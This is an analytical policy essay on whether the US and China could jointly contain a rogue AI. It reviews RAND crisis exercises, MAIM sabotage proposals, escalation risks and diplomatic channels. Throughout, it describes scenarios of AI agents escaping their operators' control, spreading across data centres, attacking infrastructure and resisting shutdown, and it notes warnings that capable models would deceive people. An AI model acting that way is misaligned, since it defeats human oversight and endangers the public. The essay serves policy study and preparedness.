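Some of China's most prominent scientists are much more explicit. In June 2025, the computer scientist Andrew Yao warned of "existential risks" and said sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. In April 2026, Zeng Yi, who directs an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

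Their statements appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, chose quotations that support its case, so the collection can't show how common such views are. However, according to a publication from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, many experts in both countries have similar concerns.

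Two observers at the same Shanghai conference formed different impressions. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" still meant security and control of information, and he found that the laboratories' priorities largely omitted the risk of losing control of AI. He thinks proposals focused on that risk are unlikely to make much progress in Beijing. Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and described a growing network of Chinese institutes that test advanced models.

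Graylin and colleagues may both be right, because regulators and companies can lag behind the leadership and the scientists. In a crisis, Xi might take a warning about a rogue AI seriously, but the officials checking it might have spent their careers looking for forbidden content. The claim that China cares only about growth is out of date, but it still fairly describes what many Chinese AI companies work on.

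American views also differ. Leading American AI companies warn of catastrophe while competing to build AGI. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global AI rules and "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had told Semafor in May that he was wary of even a communication channel because he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner.

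Expecting very powerful AI doesn't necessarily make a government more willing to stop it. An American official who expects AGI soon has reason to fear a rogue AI, but also to fear that losing two weeks could decide who builds AGI first. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories tend to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". An official with that view might need more evidence to accept that the danger was real, but would probably give up less by agreeing to a short pause.

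### When the AI is in only one country

Suppose rogue agents have taken over servers in several American data centres and are disrupting hospitals, and nobody has found copies of them in China. Washington asks Beijing to block traffic from the affected networks, search Chinese data centres for copies, and shut down for three days the Chinese computing clusters the agents have been trying to enter.

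Beijing would probably block the traffic within hours, since that protects China and requires no trust in Washington. It would also have its own reasons to search, though it might keep the results to itself. The shutdown would be much harder to accept. As far as anyone knows, the clusters are clean, and China would lose three days of work on them while its rival was already losing computing power. Once the traffic was blocked, some officials would argue that this was an American problem.

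The argument against them is that the agents are already trying to get in, and that the border doesn't protect the machines Chinese companies rent abroad. A likely compromise is for Beijing to shut down only the clusters where its own search finds agents. That would be reasonable if Chinese engineers could search faster than the agents spread. Otherwise it would amount to a refusal, even if Beijing didn't intend one.

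If the agents were in Chinese data centres and Beijing made the same three requests, Washington would struggle even to block the traffic, because it would have to persuade each of many private network companies to act. American cloud companies would probably search their own machines to protect their customers. Closing clean data centres within three days would be almost impossible. Companies would ask which law required it, and senators would ask why Americans should go offline because of a Chinese accident.

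But the United States would have a stronger reason to help than China had in the first case, because it couldn't shut the agents out. Its best protection would be for China to close its own border and keep the agents in. American officials would probably ask for that first, and China would then be giving up its foreign trade and communications largely to protect its rival. Beijing could reasonably want something in return. Graylin's contacts already have a favourite request: removing Chinese companies from American sanctions and export-control lists.

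## What have crisis exercises found?

In a *tabletop exercise*, players take official roles and talk through their response to an invented crisis. The exercise closest to the crisis considered here is Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that the American players wanted to move against China if it had attacked and to work with it as fast as possible if the attacker was a rogue AI, but saw almost no way to do both.

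### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Each run took two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the National Security Council's principals, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in an emergency, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Imaginary staff offered courses of action, and the group had to recommend a way forward. RAND had earlier used the same format, called "The Day After", to study nuclear proliferation and attacks on information systems, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*.

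In the first turn, someone has attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn for certain that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, so their motives are unknown.

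All four groups spent much of the first turn arguing about who was to blame. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that would ideally include China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further. It would be very hard to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for that help.

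A real crisis could make this conflict worse. If Washington spent the first week mobilising, Beijing would probably have mobilised too by the time the truth came out. RAND wrote both turns of the exercise in advance, so the players never faced a Chinese reaction to their moves. The truth would also probably take longer than a week to come out, given the delays in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases.

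The players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. These are sensible ideas, but Chinese officials might see a sudden effort to protect American command systems as preparation for war, so someone would have to explain it to them.

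Fear of another attack made players more willing to act aggressively, even when the action would be disruptive. A rogue AI that kept spreading would sustain that fear.

### Doubts about shutdowns, and a line to Beijing

In every run, players questioned whether the United States could carry out a large shutdown of robots, vehicles and control systems. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or what to shut down first, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies own and run most of these systems. Many of the robots may come from abroad, so the government would need help from foreign manufacturers. Some players suggested building in physical off switches, because compromised software might ignore an order to stop.

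Once all four groups knew that AI agents were responsible, they wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. A study by Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, found that using those weapons would probably be unworkable. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible after the agents had spread so far.

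Players in all four runs called international cooperation, including with China, vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before a crisis, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat and could use it to coordinate. One group realised that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would also need a separate, secure way to talk.

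But players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was busy. If Washington sent forces to the Pacific for that purpose, they would look to Beijing much like forces preparing to attack, and they would arrive at the same time as the request for help.

Robot Insurgency is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that Washington would cooperate. The players recommended cooperation without having to get China's agreement or decide what to offer in return. The second turn also removed any doubt that the danger was real, which raises q in the shutdown formula from 0.6 to 1. If the other values from the first example stay the same, this lowers the trust needed to join from 0.60 to 0.43.

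The players' doubts about shutdowns count against this, because being sure of the danger gives someone little reason to join a shutdown that will probably fail.

### Who the players were

Smith and colleagues' participant table adds up to 50 people, 17 of them current or former US officials. All 11 players in the fourth run were officials, while the third run had one official among 12 players, nine of whom were junior analysts. The report mostly combines the four runs, so it is hard to tell whether the officials reasoned differently from the analysts.

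RAND's exercise had no Chinese team, and RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs. The report doesn't include a count of how many players preferred each course of action, and such a count would prove little with only four groups. Even if all four agreed to cooperate, that couldn't rule out a refusal rate of around one in two, because if 53% of groups like these would refuse, four in a row would still all agree about one time in twenty.

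### Changing China's role

RAND has used the same format for many other crises. The table compares Robot Insurgency with four of them, in which China's role varies considerably.

| Scenario | Runs and players | What has China done? | What did players favour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 players | Suspected of the attack until players learn that AI agents did it | Pre-emption against China, or cooperation against a rogue AI |
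| Two Moonshots | 6 runs | Begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months | Divided between pressure and an understanding with China |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 runs | Built a powerful cyber AI, and may have attacked the United States | Many favoured pressure, including sabotage |
| Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 players | No specific Chinese action in RAND's summary | Mainly protection against outbreaks |
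| Societal Warfare | 7 runs | Stirred up unrest over AI, then attacked AI infrastructure | No clear choice, since players doubted that the usual responses would work |

In the Two Moonshots exercise, players learn of China's programme from American intelligence, and then a US company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players' recommendations depended on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

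The players split even though they all had the same briefing. Some gave more weight to the risk of losing to China, and others to the risk of a disaster that would hurt both countries. A real cabinet could easily contain both groups, and Beijing might then receive both an offer and a threat from the same administration.

Cyber Surprise is the most worrying of the five. According to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, its players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. In the scenario, they learn that China has an AI called LING MAO that can find and repair software flaws, and American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks. Within a week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecoms companies, and Taiwan's systems fail as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't prove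 that the Chinese government ordered anything. LING MAO may have escaped its operators' control, or someone else may be exploiting the confusion.

Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use their remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". Some suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the model.

If a rogue AI were exploiting software flaws, China's best defence would be to repair its networks as fast as possible. The repairs would also shut out American spies, which is what alarmed the players in the exercise. So even if the United States had asked for the repairs as part of a joint response, they could still look like preparations for a fight.

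In the Viral Uplift exercise, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups try to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the senior officials, analysts and specialists who played it debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. According to ThinkTankWeekly's brief summary of the report (2026), they also favoured more medical countermeasures and thought that containing the AI capabilities was probably infeasible.

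A government can protect its own country without trusting Beijing or hearing back from it. This option would appeal to any government that doubted a joint response would work, and it is compatible with a refusal. But even this choice needs some cooperation, because early warning of an outbreak works much better if other countries share what they know.

China is more hostile in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, where it exploits American anger about job losses and AI safety before physically attacking AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and cyberattacks apart in time to respond. An official who had practised this scenario might be quicker to dismiss a genuine Chinese warning about an American AI as propaganda.

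Among the five scenarios, Robot Insurgency was where players leaned most clearly towards cooperation, after learning that a rogue AI was responsible. In Cyber Surprise, a runaway AI was only one possibility, and many players still wanted sabotage. Certainty about the cause may explain the difference, but so may the fact that China has just gained a visible advantage in Cyber Surprise and has gained nothing in Robot Insurgency.

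Knowing the cause wouldn't remove the rivalry either. In 26 other RAND games about AI's effects on jobs and the economy, players thought that speeding up AI to keep pace with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could make the United States lose ground. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* reports that the players found no easy answer.

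### Games with an opponent

In the Robot Insurgency exercise, players discussed what China might do, but nobody played China. Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI, usually has four teams representing technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that the companies generally end up racing. They stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI.

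TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 players, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the US team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. No team spent anything on safety research that turn. The moderator warned that a catastrophe was now a matter of time and that the teams' best hope was to work together. The teams kept racing because they didn't trust each other. In the game's 2027, one team released a model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model escaped and killed everyone.

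The game's ending is weak evidence of what would happen in reality. As TIME points out, its creators believe that very powerful AI will arrive soon and is highly likely to be dangerous, and they built those beliefs into the rules. It is more interesting that the players didn't cooperate even after the moderator, whose word was final, told them that racing would end in disaster. Two governments would have no such authority to tell them the danger was real. On the other hand, losing had no real consequences for the Paris players, so they had less reason to avoid it than governments would.

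Jake Sullivan told TIME that in 2022, as national security adviser, he started a similar planning process at the White House, in which officials worked through possible American and Chinese moves in an AI race. Officials from the departments of defence, state, energy and commerce met in the Situation Room with intelligence and science officials. The details are classified, and Sullivan won't say how the exercises ended.

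RAND has also built games about the rivalry itself. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when a competitor might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other side's AI programme, and how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks players will take. Both questions matter to a government that suspects a shutdown request is really sabotage. But RAND's summary reports no results, and RAND describes what it learned from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. An earlier RAND game, Tsunami, described in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), looks more broadly at how national leaders might behave as AGI arrives.

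### Who speaks for China?

An American playing China can expose weaknesses in an American plan, but will tend to portray the China that Americans expect. Using an AI system instead doesn't solve this. On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played Washington in a crisis over Taiwan, and an AI agent played Beijing. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that the think tank had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

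That may be a good way to practise defending against Chinese hackers, but it is a poor guide to how China would respond to a request for help. A record of past attacks shows mainly how China attacks, so the agent can learn little from it about how Chinese leaders would act if they were frightened of something other than the United States.

It is also hard to know why an AI player acts as it does. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. They think researchers still don't know why such players escalate. If an AI playing Beijing refused a shutdown, the refusal might come from the doctrine in its training, the wording of its instructions or some tendency of the underlying model.

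Chinese and American experts have discussed related crises, but in a dialogue where nobody had to make decisions under time pressure. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which is based on talks between experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University, presents one American and one Chinese view of how the two countries could limit military AI. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, the experts described how a defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity. The other country could mistake the response for a deliberate attack and retaliate before anyone knew what had happened.

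Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed a military hotline on which officials could describe an incident as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last category would let a government give an early warning without claiming to know the cause.

Jiang's proposal is better evidence of how Chinese specialists think than anything an American player or an AI agent could invent. But Jiang is a professor writing about accidents in calm conditions, which is much easier than being a minister who must decide by evening whether to switch off Shanghai's data centres.

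European officials, whose help a joint response would need, have been practising separately. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues held sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials acted as cabinet members (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026).

AI companies run exercises too. OpenAI says its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a republished Axios report. The report also found that executives at several companies were planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, mostly by educating members of Congress. That focus is understandable, but the companies would also hold the logs and off switches that both governments would need in a crisis.

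### Why exercises can't predict a decision

The exercises are most useful for finding gaps that already exist. Players in Robot Insurgency couldn't say which systems to disconnect first or how. Washington would benefit from a better answer to that question even if the attack in the scenario never happens. Exercises can also show which facts people ask for and which of their preferred measures conflict.

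RAND makes limited claims for these exercises. Rich Girven describes the goal of 52 runs of nine scenarios as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which covers 26 games including Cyber Surprise, likewise collects the issues, capabilities and plans that players considered important. A list of needs drawn from such exercises is much easier to defend than an estimate of how often a government would agree.

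A player who recommends closing the banks doesn't have to deal with people who can't withdraw their money. In Robot Insurgency, players were also advising an imaginary president, while in a real crisis Trump or Xi could reject the advice. RAND looked for players who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, as well as people from agencies that AGI might affect. These players may take a warning about rogue AI more seriously than a president's other advisers would.

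More carefully controlled games could measure some of this. Booth and Reddie (2026) explain in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that when a threat deters an attack in the real world, nothing happens, so nobody can tell whether the other side ever meant to attack. In a game, they add, researchers can watch a player prepare an attack, receive a threat and back down. If enough people play, researchers can also compare results statistically.

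Researchers could use the same method to test whether players would agree to a joint shutdown, giving every group the same crisis and the same request from a rival. Half the groups, picked at random, would see only the rival's summary of the evidence, and the other half would also find traces of the AI on their own machines. If 40% of the first groups agreed and 60% of the second did, the difference would show how much independent evidence matters to people like the players.

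Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take roughly 100 groups in each half, or about 2,400 people at 12 to a group. Testing individuals online would be much cheaper, but it would leave out the arguments between ministers that might decide the outcome. Results from American players wouldn't show what convinces officials in Beijing, so at least some of the groups would have to be Chinese.

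## What happens if one government acts without the other's consent?

If the two governments can't agree on a joint response, one may turn to a *unilateral response*, a measure with effects abroad taken without the other's consent. The other government then sees damage to its networks or data centres and has to decide whether this is an attempt to contain the AI or the start of a war. It is most likely to judge correctly if the damage is limited, matches an earlier warning and leaves military systems working.

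### From refusal to retaliation

Suppose Washington asks Beijing to close eight data centres because of rogue agents, and Beijing refuses because its own engineers have found agents in only three. That night, American cyber forces break into all eight and wipe the machines. A payments company and a hospital network fail, and Chinese engineers soon find foreign code. Chinese officials can easily guess who is responsible, because Washington named the same eight sites that afternoon, but they can't tell whether more attacks will follow.

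Beijing could also act without Washington's consent. If AI agents in an American data centre were attacking Chinese hospitals and the president had no quick legal way to shut it down, Chinese hackers might do it themselves. The centre's American owner might disclose the hack before the White House understood it, and Congress would want a response.

In either case, several things could still stop the escalation.

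| Moment | What could go wrong | What could stop escalation |
|---|---|---|
| After the refusal | The proposer decides that only force is left | A smaller request, or cutting its own links to the infected sites |
| Just before the action | Secrecy makes it look like a surprise attack | A message giving the targets, the method and the end time |
| First damage | Officials blame the rival for everything that fails, including what the AI broke | Comparing the damage with the message and checking military systems |
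| First reply | The reply does more harm than the original action | A limited, reversible reply, or a demand for compensation |
| After the reply | Both militaries go on alert while the AI spreads | A pause in which each side reports where it still sees the AI |

A government will be reluctant to message the other side before it acts, because that gives the other side time to block the operation. The government proposing the operation could instead send the message as the operation begins, which is less reassuring but better than sending none.

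A simple calculation shows why the choice of targets matters so much. Let p be the chance, in the eyes of the damaged country, that a war has begun. Let W be what it loses by waiting a day if that is true, and R what it loses by hitting back if it isn't. It does better to hit back at once only if p × W is greater than (1 − p) × R, or in other words if

p > R / (W + R)

Suppose, for illustration, that the harm from waiting if this is war (W) is 20 and the harm from retaliating if it isn't (R) is 80. Officials should then wait unless they are more than 80% sure that this is war. If the operation has also cut military communications, they may fear that they won't be able to respond tomorrow. If that fear raises W to 120, the threshold falls to 40%, and the same evidence could lead them to retaliate instead of investigate.

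A country whose forces can survive an attack can safely wait. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to give a state high confidence in a disarming first strike against well-prepared nuclear forces. If leaders in both capitals believed this, W would stay fairly low. But Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so its leaders might worry sooner.

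Fearon also notes that when a military suspects hackers are in its systems, it can't be sure whether a failure is the enemy's work or its own fault. He thinks this could make both sides a little more reluctant to start a war. In a rogue AI crisis, however, the AI could also have caused the failure, and the government that had just acted openly would probably get the blame for the AI's damage too.

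Mueller presumes that wars don't start by accident, and thinks the historical evidence for this is strong. If he is right, some leader would still have to choose war after the first damage, which would leave time for the measures in the table. But he warns that small conflicts can grow, and that nobody knows in advance how limited an attack must be to avoid any risk of a nuclear response.

### Why a pulse weapon would look like a first strike

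Vermeer warned that if a government used a nuclear electromagnetic pulse against a rogue AI, other nuclear powers would see it as a first strike. Satellites and radar can detect a missile and estimate where it is going, but they can't show its purpose. Until it explodes, a warhead meant to burn out computers from high altitude looks much like one meant for a city.

Even after the explosion, leaders couldn't be sure whether it was the start of a nuclear attack. A country planning one would have good reason to begin by disrupting its enemy's power and communications, as the electromagnetic pulse does. Leaders would then have minutes to decide whether more warheads were coming, with less information than before. An explanation from the other government might not get through, and leaders couldn't rely on it if it did, because a real attacker would send the same one.

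Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists actions China might take to stop an American superintelligence project, and puts an electromagnetic pulse attack last, as the most severe and least likely. It says a small number of detonations is thought to be enough to set AI development back by years, far fewer than Vermeer's estimate for the mainland United States. The smaller number would hardly make the launch look less like a first strike. Delaney expects that an attacker might send several weapons so that some got past American defences, and American early-warning crews train to spot several missiles flying towards the country.

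### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes that governments threaten sabotage long before any AI escapes. It calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, argues that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. A rival that keeps control of it could dominate everyone else, and one that loses control would endanger everyone. Other states will therefore sabotage the project, and once every government expects this, none should try to gain a monopoly. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy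 the other even after being attacked. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat to stop a project before it is finished.

The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage spoils its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable its data centres or the power they need.
4. Physical strikes destroy data centres and other AI infrastructure.
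5. Wider hostilities threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

MAIM only works if each government can see the other's progress and damage its project. Both need to know roughly which developments would bring an attack, and leaders have to care enough about the likely losses to hold back. The projects must also stay vulnerable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) advise governments not to harden AI projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people.

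### Could the threat work?

To decide when to attack, a government needs to know how far its rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates this difficulty, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers would recognise the critical point soon enough. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do. Developers can also make a model much more capable after its main training. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service could easily be slower.

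Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence more dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that lax security at most AI laboratories lets capable states learn a good deal about the work there, and that governments can agree on inspections. In the original proposal, the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand those inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government may need the inspections to know which projects to threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger exists without MAIM, but that doesn't make it safe to threaten sabotage on the basis of guesses.

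Analysts also disagree about what should trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where everyone knows that a nuclear attack crosses the line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose to draw the line at "intelligence recursion", AI systems developing better AI with no human involvement. But companies can approach that point in many small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. MIRI adds that intelligence recursion comes very late, so there may be little time to respond. It would prefer limits on advanced chip production or on large concentrations of chips.

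Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give rivals months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. But a vague threat is much easier to misunderstand when it covers training a better model, which is ordinary business for an AI company, than when it covers a plainly hostile act like shutting down a country's power grid.

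The third objection is that the computers are too scattered. RAND's Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. MIRI expects most sabotage to cause only delays, since developers can go back to an earlier saved copy of a model. It cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued more slowly.

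Saboteurs could probably slow a large training project. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge data centres, which give off too much heat to go underground easily. The supply chains for chips are fragile, and protecting all of this would take time and money that a country in a race can't spare. Saboteurs would have much more trouble with a rogue AI that had already escaped, since it would need far fewer machines.

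Wildeford and Delaney doubt that retaliation would be as reliable, or attackers as easy to identify, under MAIM as under nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because the saboteur acts before the project succeeds and can stay anonymous. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

That answers only half of the objection, because the victim may want to retaliate even if the saboteur may not need to, and the victim, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons. Anonymous sabotage would also be especially dangerous during a loss of control over an AI. Engineers facing an unexplained data centre failure would have to consider a rogue AI, a foreign attack and their own error as possible causes.

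RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a country would lose its AI programme whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat is still useful because it makes racing slower and more expensive, and because a country that keeps racing reveals its intentions. But a government that has concluded its rival wants to dominate may feel forced into a much bigger attack.

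Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that Washington backs down instead of risking a world war. Together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25% chance of working as predicted. They also imply a 17% chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down, a figure as credible as the 25% because it rests on the same estimates. All three estimates are personal judgements, and Delaney notes that the same reasoning applies with the countries reversed.

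### Sabotage by consent

Once a government is known to favour sabotage, its rival has a new reason to distrust its warnings. If the rival agreed to a request to switch off its data centres, it would give the government the same result as sabotage. MAIM was proposed by private authors, but many players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise also wanted to sabotage a Chinese AI. Chinese officials could suspect the US of such a policy without an official announcement, and American officials could suspect Beijing of the same thing.

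The shutdown formula illustrates the effect. In the first example, a government put the chance that the danger was real at 60% and needed to be more than 60% confident in its partner. If it now sees a one-in-three chance that the warning is a pretext, it lowers its estimate of the danger to 40% and needs to be more than 75% confident. It will also trust its partner less, because a partner that wants to sabotage it is unlikely to switch off its own computers as promised.

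Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage could lead to an agreement. They say rivals that distrust each other would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating. The ability to sabotage would let them enforce the deal, and fear of being sabotaged would give reluctant governments a reason to sign.

The same example partly supports them. Suppose a government that refuses the shutdown faces a 50% chance of sabotage, with a loss of 20, and joining removes that risk. Refusing then carries an average loss of 10, and the trust it needs to join falls from 0.60 to 0.40, or from 0.75 to 0.50 if it also suspects a pretext. With these invented numbers, the pressure to join outweighs the extra suspicion. But the calculation leaves out the chance that giving in will invite another threat. MIRI says states have reason to resist this kind of blackmail, especially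 if the threat extends beyond dangerous AI projects.

The argument is more convincing for inspections that governments negotiate over several years, because they would have time to test each other's promises and could offer something in return. In a crisis lasting hours, threatening to shut down another country's data centres unless it did so itself would confirm a suspicious government's fears. Delaney is more hopeful that a gradual escalation, beginning with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, would leave time to negotiate. That seems plausible for a slow contest over superintelligence, but a fast-spreading rogue AI would leave less time between steps.

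### Riding out a rival's progress

RAND's "Rideout" strategy gives nearly the opposite advice about protecting AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race to AGI or slowing it down. They want to make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

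Resilience lowers W in the calculation above. A country that can lose several data centres and keep working has less reason to hit back before it knows what happened, and less reason to attack first if a rival pulls ahead. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, argues that resilience also helps a country compete, so the idea may appeal to officials who mainly want to win.

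In an earlier chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller writes that such protection could include active defences, hidden facilities, stronger buildings and software, and spare capacity in allied countries. Much of the cost comes up front, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. The US government would also have to persuade private companies to accept less efficient operations. Mueller still thinks many resilience measures are attractive because they pose little threat to anyone else.

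Rivals may see a country's efforts to protect its data centres from attack as threatening. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden and heavily protected race to superintelligence would invite panic. Spare sites seem fairly harmless, but rivals could take a secret underground data centre as a sign that its owner was preparing to race whatever they did. Mueller acknowledges that a country can't make itself as safe as possible from attack while also staying vulnerable to reassure others.

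Backup power and spare sites that help a data centre survive an enemy attack could also help a rogue AI inside it survive a shutdown. The owner would need a reliable way to switch off the computers, and would have to prevent foreign hackers and the AI itself from taking control of it.

Even so, Rideout is a better starting point than MAIM for two governments that may one day need each other's help. Neither government has to attack the other to carry out Rideout, and it remains useful to one even if the other refuses to cooperate. But it doesn't try to slow AI development, and a resilient country could still need a joint response if an AI escaped.

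Mazarr would combine resilience with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI progress. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with a series of separate dangers instead of one moment when a country gains absolute power. If he is wrong, the promises would be much harder to sustain. He accepts that promises alone wouldn't overcome the lack of trust, but they could make a shutdown request look less like sabotage.

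Such a promise would have to deal with rogue AI explicitly. If it covered infected data centres, a government would give up the right to act alone even when the other side refused to help. But an exception for those data centres would let a government justify sabotaging its rival simply by claiming that an AI had escaped.

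## Would the existing US-China channels work in a crisis?

The existing channels would probably not work fast enough in a crisis. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an *incident channel*, a line for warning each other about serious AI incidents. By late November, neither government had said publicly who would answer it, what counts as an incident or how soon a warning has to arrive. The two countries also have older lines, but Beijing has sometimes chosen not to talk on them during a crisis.

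### From Geneva to Beijing

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American team, and the foreign ministry's director for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced models and complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The talks ended without a joint statement or a date for a second round.

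That mismatch explains much of the stalling. Beijing wanted to discuss export controls, which Washington treated as a security matter and not open to bargaining. A diplomat responsible for North America was also better placed to lodge protests than to work out what an escaped model might do.

A member of the outgoing Biden team urged Trump's officials to continue the dialogue, but they took a "far more laissez-faire" view and didn't seem interested, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*.

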